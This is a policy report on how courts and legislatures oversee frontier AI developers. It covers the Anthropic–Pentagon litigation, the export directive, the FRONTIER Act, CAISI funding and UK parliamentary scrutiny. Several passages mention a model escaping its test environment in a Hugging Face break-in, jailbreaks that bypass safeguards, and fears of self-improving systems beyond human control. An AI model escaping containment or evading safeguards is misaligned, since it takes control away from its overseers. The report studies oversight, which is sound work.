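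The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the dates of the Washington case, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports the expected appeal.

A preliminary injunction stops an action while the case continues. Lin's injunction covered the supply-chain designation, President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company. Lin thought the stated reasons were probably "pretextual" and the real motive was "unlawful retaliation" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The government appealed on 2 April. The next day, the agency that manages federal purchasing said it was restoring Anthropic's technology, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply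 Chain Risk “Designation”*.

By August, Lin could examine the government's full record, which amounted to a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a system or secretly add unwanted functions to it. Lin held that this covers hidden attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could access models already running on secure systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press.

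The government's conduct also counted against it. Days before the government called Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. The Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after the designation. Lin also found that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse it from giving the company notice and a chance to reply, and that Hegseth had not properly considered less drastic measures, such as ceasing to buy the product.

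In April, the Washington judges began by weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued, as Lin later would, that the Pentagon could just not buy the model. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) describes the judges as doubtful. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable because a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, which Lin had accepted.

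Different statutes explain only part of this disagreement. Considering much the same events, the two courts also disagreed about the government's motive and about how far judges should question an official who cites a military risk. Thayer (2026), speaking for a think tank close to the administration, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer accepts, however, that the government cannot end judicial review by citing "national security". On the other side, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the Washington majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

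For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts, while Lin's ruling protects the company from the wider bans. This could change again if the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, and counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

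### Licences and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits government control of speech, and courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission before someone can publish. Courts have not settled whether the amendment covers frontier models. The EFF, a digital rights group, compares export controls on models with the controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s. In those cases, courts began to accept that code is speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But the best-known ruling, from a federal appeals court in 1999, did not become a lasting precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government loosened its rules.

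A model is also a less natural fit for speech protection than an encryption program, because programmers can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can read billions of numerical weights that way. The government could argue that it is regulating what a machine does, such as breaking into a hospital's network, and not what anyone says. A developer could answer that a language model produces language and that the developer's training choices shape what the model writes. In 2025 the judge in *Garcia v. Character.AI* was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case.

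Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections, even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, and to stop a film he had to go to court and prove that it was unprotected. Rasser's proposed agency would meet much of this standard because it has deadlines and puts the burden of proof on the government, while a system with secret criteria and no deadline would not.

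Open-weight models raise the speech question most directly, because their developers publish the weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants to extend speech protection further by having lawyers look for cases in which creating, distributing and using frontier AI counts as protected expression. The post also raises the worry that a win broad enough to stop an arbitrary ban might stop milder safety rules.

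Reporting duties are safer from legal challenge than licences, but courts can still block them. Courts generally let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about their products. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech, because the reports forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how it tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons, which looks more like a fact about a product. A developer could still claim that the state was making it express an opinion about which risks are catastrophic.

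### The June directive in court

The Commerce Department never published the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the order's most likely legal basis. The Act allows the department to send private licence letters about activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Past letters usually named particular buyers, but the June order covered every foreign national. Commerce would also have to connect a way to bypass a model's safeguards to a purpose for which the Act allows such letters. Outsiders cannot tell how it did so.

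Next comes the question of whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have been controlling:

- The weights are the easiest to treat as technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would reach some foreign employees and no ordinary users.
- Some answers might count, because the export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyber attacks. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, not a recipe or a tax form.
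- Access to the running model is what the order seems to have covered. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Anthropic could argue that the bill would be unnecessary if existing law already covered remote access. The government could reply that legislatures sometimes pass laws to clarify existing ones. To defend a ban on all access under the second theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disputed.

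The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. This limits how much Anthropic can gain from *Loper Bright*, under which a judge no longer has to accept the department's reading of "export". A company can still argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but it must show more than an ordinary legal mistake. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to "a Hail Mary pass", the long throw that American football teams try when little else is left. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made such a claim in 2022 against its place on an export blacklist, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote both that opinion and the September ruling against Anthropic.

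The exemption does not remove constitutional claims. Anthropic could have argued retaliation again, pointing to Hegseth's celebration of the shutdown and to the rival models that the government left alone. The government would have had a better answer than the Pentagon did, because a report from outside the government had described a specific weakness and Anthropic, by the official account, had refused to fix it. Anthropic could also have objected that it got no chance to respond. When the government labels a company a security threat, the D.C. Circuit normally requires it to give notice, share its unclassified evidence and hear a reply, unless there is real urgency. So that claim too would probably have depended on how dangerous the weakness was. A judge might have had to decide that from classified evidence that Anthropic's lawyers could not see.

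Anthropic had the clearest right to sue, since the order named it and cost it money. Its foreign employees lost access to tools they worked with. Customers could also try to sue, and one, Legion LegalTech, told a court that the shutdown was threatening its business. An American customer would face the objection that the order applied only to foreigners and that Anthropic chose to cut everyone off. The customer would reply that Anthropic had no other practical way to comply. Users might also rely on the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information since 1965, but only if a model's answers count as protected speech.

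Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, which would normally make a lawsuit over it moot, leaving the court nothing to decide. American courts allow exceptions when a defendant stops a challenged practice by choice and can't show that it won't resume it, and when a dispute is likely to recur but always ends before a court can rule. Both exceptions fit reasonably well, since the government had not given up the power it claimed and the shutdown lasted less than three weeks. The government would answer that Anthropic had agreed to new terms and that any future order would rest on different facts. The dispute over Mythos 5 was still going in July, because foreign customers still had no access. However, Anthropic had little reason to keep fighting a department that could send it another letter.

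### The secret framework and the state laws

Protect Democracy, a non-profit watchdog, sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September 2026 to find out what the government's review of frontier models involves (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It asked for a preliminary injunction the same day. The group wants the framework that the White House says it completed on 1 August, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The government had still not published the framework in mid-October.

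This kind of suit only decides what the public may read, so a win would not make the framework unlawful. The government can withhold classified material and companies' confidential information, so the cyber tests would probably stay secret. The government would find it harder to justify withholding the name of the statute it relies on. Knowing the statute would help a developer or customer judge whether a second lawsuit, about the framework itself, could succeed.

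The federal government and companies are both challenging state laws. The Harvard Law Review describes the administration as trying to get uniform rules without passing legislation, by pressing courts and agencies to disable state laws. The Justice Department cannot rely on an executive order alone to displace a state law. Pre-emption requires a federal statute or a valid regulation made under one, and Congress has passed no safety law for frontier developers.

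The department could argue instead that differing state rules burden trade between the states, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. Courts were more receptive to this argument in the early days of the internet, when websites often had no practical way to apply different rules in different states. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, although most of the pork sold in California comes from other states. Requiring companies to file incident reports with California seems less burdensome than requiring farmers in other states to rebuild their pig farms.

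Companies are more likely to rely on free speech arguments. In July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, dislike both the tools and the company but think the law is unconstitutionally broad. The case concerns what a product may generate, so even a complete win for xAI would not decide whether a state can demand safety plans or incident reports.

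### How much protection courts give

Lin's injunction came 17 days after Anthropic filed its suit, which is fast for a case of this size, and took effect a week later. If Anthropic had sued on the day of the June order and the court had moved at the same pace, an injunction would have taken effect five days after Fable 5 was back online. A judge can issue a temporary order within days in an emergency, but would be ruling on a dangerous capability with very little evidence. Courts are better suited to reviewing sanctions that last for months, like the Pentagon's, than a shutdown that a company can end sooner by negotiating.

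Judges' lack of technical expertise matters less than critics suggest when the dispute is about how the government behaved. Lin did not need to understand how Claude works to notice that a memo was dated after the decision it explained. A judge would have much more trouble deciding whether a jailbreak gave attackers a serious advantage or only exposed flaws they already knew about. A written finding from CAISI would help, because both sides could bring experts to challenge or defend it. Without such a finding, the judge has to choose between the account of a company with a product to sell and that of officials who say they cannot reveal what they know.

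Courts' most serious weakness is their deference to the government on security. The Washington ruling left the designation in place even though Anthropic says the blacklisting has lost it billions of dollars in business. Some deference is sensible, since judges cannot know as much as the Pentagon about how a model might fail in battle. But a government that expects deference has a reason to describe an ordinary disagreement as a security risk. Lin enforced requirements such as notice, a written record and a search for milder measures, which limit this temptation without asking a judge to assess the danger. The Pentagon could still have stopped buying Claude under these requirements.

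Courts also protect developers far better than they protect the public. A company can challenge an order to withdraw its model, but someone who thinks the model is dangerous usually cannot force an overseer to act. The US Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts generally cannot review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law, and the EU AI Office is similarly free not to act on a complaint. An overseer that does nothing will therefore probably answer only to the legislature.

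## What legislatures can do

A legislature can create an oversight body, fund it, question its staff and close it. It can also order an idle body to act, which courts rarely do.

### How a legislature controls an overseer

A founding statute is the most durable control a legislature has over an oversight body, because only another statute can change it. Neither AISI nor CAISI has one, so ministers and officials could rename both bodies and rewrite their missions without a legislative vote.

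Budgets give legislatures less precise control. The US Congress can attach conditions to CAISI's funding, but the UK House of Commons votes on the Cabinet Office's spending as a whole and cannot increase it. MPs last rejected a government spending request in 1919.

A legislature can also demand regular reports, hold hearings, send in auditors and insist on approving the head of the oversight body. A sunset clause ends a body or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

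| Control | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | None | None (bills pending) | A Commission decision created it; the AI Act sets its tasks |
| Budget | Part of the Cabinet Office's total | Congress, up to $10 million for 2026 | Part of the EU budget, which Parliament and member states approve |
| Reports required by a statute on the body | None | None | Commission must evaluate the Office by August 2028 |
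| Hearings | Yes, but officials speak for ministers | Yes, with subpoenas | Yes, without subpoenas |
| Approval of its head | No | No | No (Parliament approves the whole Commission) |
| Outside audit | National Audit Office | Government Accountability Office | European Court of Auditors |
| Expiry date | None | None | None for the Office |

The European Parliament or the EU's member states can also veto any change the Commission makes to the computing threshold for models with systemic risk, provided they do so within three months. The US Supreme Court struck down a similar veto in 1983, so Congress needs a new law to overturn an agency's rule, and the President can refuse to sign it.

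### CAISI before the House Science Committee

On 25 June 2026 the House Science, Space and Technology Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would put CAISI into law. The bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate bill.

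That would double CAISI's 2026 budget, but it is less than a quarter of the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thinks the centre needs. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on technical experts.

Obernolte had already released a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan on 4 June. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that it would also put CAISI into law, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and have it write voluntary standards and receive reports of critical safety incidents. The centre's director would oversee evaluations of American and competitors' AI systems. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*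 (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director. Such a law would stop a secretary from abolishing CAISI, but the Senate would have no say over who ran it.

On the day of the CAISI vote, the Science Committee also voted 29–0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024 and gives academic researchers public compute and data. The committee was less willing to examine the effects of private computing. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centres' energy and water use if she offered an amendment about surrounding communities. The chairman, Brian Babin, replied that he encouraged debate but members should not assume the committee would consider every amendment.

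Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. The CAISI bill was presumably among them. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then has to start again.

A must-pass bill may offer a better route. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, points out that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defence bill. The last one was 1,259 pages long, so a clause on CAISI could pass as part of such a bill with very little debate. Congress could also increase CAISI's budget without a new statute, and one of the June draft's backers was already seeking more money for CAISI in the 2027 spending bills (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan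 release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*).

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The June draft was 269 pages and also covered fraud, education and AI's effects on jobs. On 23 July its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) says the bill was developed within the broader framework, and the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* says it supplies legislative text for one part of the draft. But the sponsors changed that part considerably.

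| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating the development of models | Rules for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
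| How long | Three years | No expiry date |

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets three levels of duty. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release it and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also register, follow a published safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and report on the risks of using their models internally. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, need ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation.

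The federal definition of an incident is broader than California's or New York's because it includes any "loss of control" of a model, even if nobody is hurt. It would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

The bill also defines an acceptable level of risk, which few laws attempt. Safeguards must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a model promises $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would refuse that bet, especially if the developer received most of the benefits and strangers bore the damage. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that developers would make this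 calculation themselves before release. A verification organisation would check the largest developers' work, but smaller ones would only need an auditor to confirm that they had followed their own frameworks.

Congress would keep little control over the new office. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who writes the rules, so senators would not get to question a nominee. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

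Congress would get more information than it does now. Starting in 2028, the Under Secretary would send it an annual summary of incidents, without company names. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the verification organisations were independent of the industry.

### Congress and the power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one a developer uses only internally. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new ones. The developer could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

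Congress would hear about each order within three days. If Commerce had used this power against Anthropic on 12 June 2026, four committees would have received the order and its preliminary basis by 15 June. The order would have lapsed by 27 July unless a final one had replaced it. Before it became final, courts could have heard only some constitutional claims against it.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Its casualty and damage thresholds are the same as California's. An official worried about a smaller risk, such as a jailbreak that exposed a few software flaws, could argue that the procedure did not apply and send another export control letter. To close this gap, Congress would also have to limit the export control law.

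After the Hugging Face break-in, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, asked in August for new language on containing models. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam wanted the committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. The bill as introduced requires developers to protect their models from theft and respond to incidents, but it does not explicitly require them to keep a model inside its test environment. Such a requirement would apply earlier than a 72-hour report, which officials receive only after an escape.

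The bill, H.R. 9925, was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The House also referred it to the Science Committee, so two chairmen can delay it.

### Whether Congress should displace state laws

In summer 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, congressional leaders left another proposal to pre-empt such laws out of the defence bill. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) noted that the December proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Obernolte and Trahan's proposal is easier to defend because it offers federal duties in exchange for pre-emption.

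The main argument for pre-emption is that catastrophic risks cross state borders and that the federal government has the intelligence agencies and laboratories to assess them. Trahan's office argued in a document on the June draft that the federal government can better implement transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards. A developer would deal with one office instead of several. State attorneys general could still request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the law. The maximum penalty, $1 million a day for each violation, would be tougher than California's, which has no daily multiplier.

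Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current minimum into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Both criticisms appear in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some conservatives also object. The administration wants pre-emption in order to help innovation, but the Texas Republican Chip Roy has called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

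The July bill addresses part of this criticism by leaving states free to protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill targets closely related state laws, such as those in California, New York and Illinois. ARI still fears that courts will read it more broadly. States could also argue for a narrower reading, because the bill bars them from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and California's are already in force.

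The timing is a more serious problem, because a developer could lawfully operate for months with fewer duties than it has now. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, the day New York's RAISE Act takes effect, the state duties would lapse at once. The Under Secretary would have until 30 June to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have until 1 January 2028 to publish federal safety frameworks. The largest developers would not need a verification organisation until a year after the first suitable one was licensed.

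Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began. It could also restore the three-year limit, which would give Congress a deadline for checking whether the federal office worked. Companies would have less certainty, but they already have to adapt to new models every few months. Without a time limit, states could not respond to a new danger unless Congress allowed it.

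### A department or a framework

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far more powerful body in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, outlaw superintelligent systems and those with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, as Reason reported in November. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would mainly license checkers and receive reports, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a model only in an emergency. The proposed department would not have to wait for an emergency, because the law would already ban certain systems, but it would still have to prove that a particular system was covered by the ban.

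The Senate would also have more control over a department. The Constitution requires Senate approval for the head of a cabinet department, but Congress can let a department's head appoint more junior officials. The President could still dismiss the new secretary at any time.

On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own plan. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a comprehensive framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. The summary mentions no new department and no power to stop a model, so it offers little to compare with the Sanders and Casar design.

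### Questions in Westminster

British select committees, groups of MPs that scrutinise each area of government, can publish embarrassing evidence but cannot make ministers act on it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's powers over AI, and the government must reply but does not have to agree.

House of Commons committees can formally summon witnesses and demand documents, but they have little means of enforcing either. The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee investigating disinformation, although he testified to the US Congress that spring. The AI companies that came to the October 2026 hearing could probably have stayed away with little consequence beyond bad publicity.

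AISI's staff are easier to summon but less free to speak, because civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules. If an MP asked AISI's director whether ministers had ignored a warning, the director would be expected to explain the government's position. A statute could instead let the director report directly to Parliament, as the Comptroller and Auditor General does on public spending.

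The Liaison Committee, made up mainly of select committee chairs, is the only committee that regularly questions the Prime Minister. Prime Minister Burnham announced his cabinet committee on AI to its members on 30 November. The cabinet committee's task is to seize AI's opportunities while managing its risks, according to *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Burnham told the MPs that AI research might soon need little or no human involvement, and that people might then be unable to understand or control how systems improved themselves.

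A cabinet committee can settle disputes between ministries, and its decisions bind every minister. It could, for example, decide whether a warning from AISI should delay a data centre deal. If the Prime Minister chaired it, the decision would probably be quick. But cabinet committees keep their papers and discussions secret, so MPs would learn what the government had decided but not who had argued against it.

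### What lawmakers are allowed to know

Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, which is rare in Congress, but he still could not say how much money CAISI needed. The people who know most about its needs work at CAISI or its host department, and they have an interest in the answer. Lawmakers have the same difficulty when they ask whether a test was good enough or a model is dangerous.

Legislatures have some advisers of their own. In the US, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a science and technology team in 2019, which took on some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had closed. The GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, so it can check what CAISI tells Congress. But its studies often take a year or more, and developers release new models much faster than that. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short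 briefings on published research, and select committees can hire specialist advisers. Neither can test a closed frontier model without its developer's agreement.

Former employees have helped fill the gap, as they did at the Commons hearing in October. Their evidence is useful on how a company behaves. It is less reliable on current models, because their knowledge goes out of date and confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say.

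Secret tests are harder to scrutinise. Members of Congress can attend classified briefings, and the Senate held its first classified briefing on AI for all senators in July 2023. The intelligence committees have staff with security clearances. But the FRONTIER Act would send notices of emergency orders to the commerce and judiciary committees, which probably have fewer cleared staff. The bill would require these notices to be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary.

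The NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models under Order 14409, and its past surveillance shows the limits of closed briefings. For years it collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The intelligence committees knew, and Senator Ron Wyden objected, but he could not tell the public what he had learned. When Wyden asked about such collection at an open hearing in March 2013, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, gave an answer he later called "clearly erroneous". Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the details that June, and Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015. Most committee members had knowingly supported the programme, but those who objected could not build public support for a change while the facts were secret.

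Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, can see secret material. Its remit covers the intelligence agencies and some parts of the Cabinet Office, and the government could agree to add AISI. But the Prime Minister reviews the committee's reports before publication and can remove sensitive passages. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but Parliament did not receive it until July 2020, after a general election.

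A legislature could limit this control by setting deadlines in law. An overseer could have 30 days after each secret test to send the full results to a legislative committee with security clearance and to publish a short notice. In the notice, the overseer would report that it had tested a model, whether it had found a serious danger and what the government had done in response, so that other lawmakers would know what to ask about. The notice could leave out the method and, for a while, the model's name.

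Committees could also ask university researchers with computing time on the National AI Research Resource to repeat a government test on an open-weight model and report whether they got the same result.
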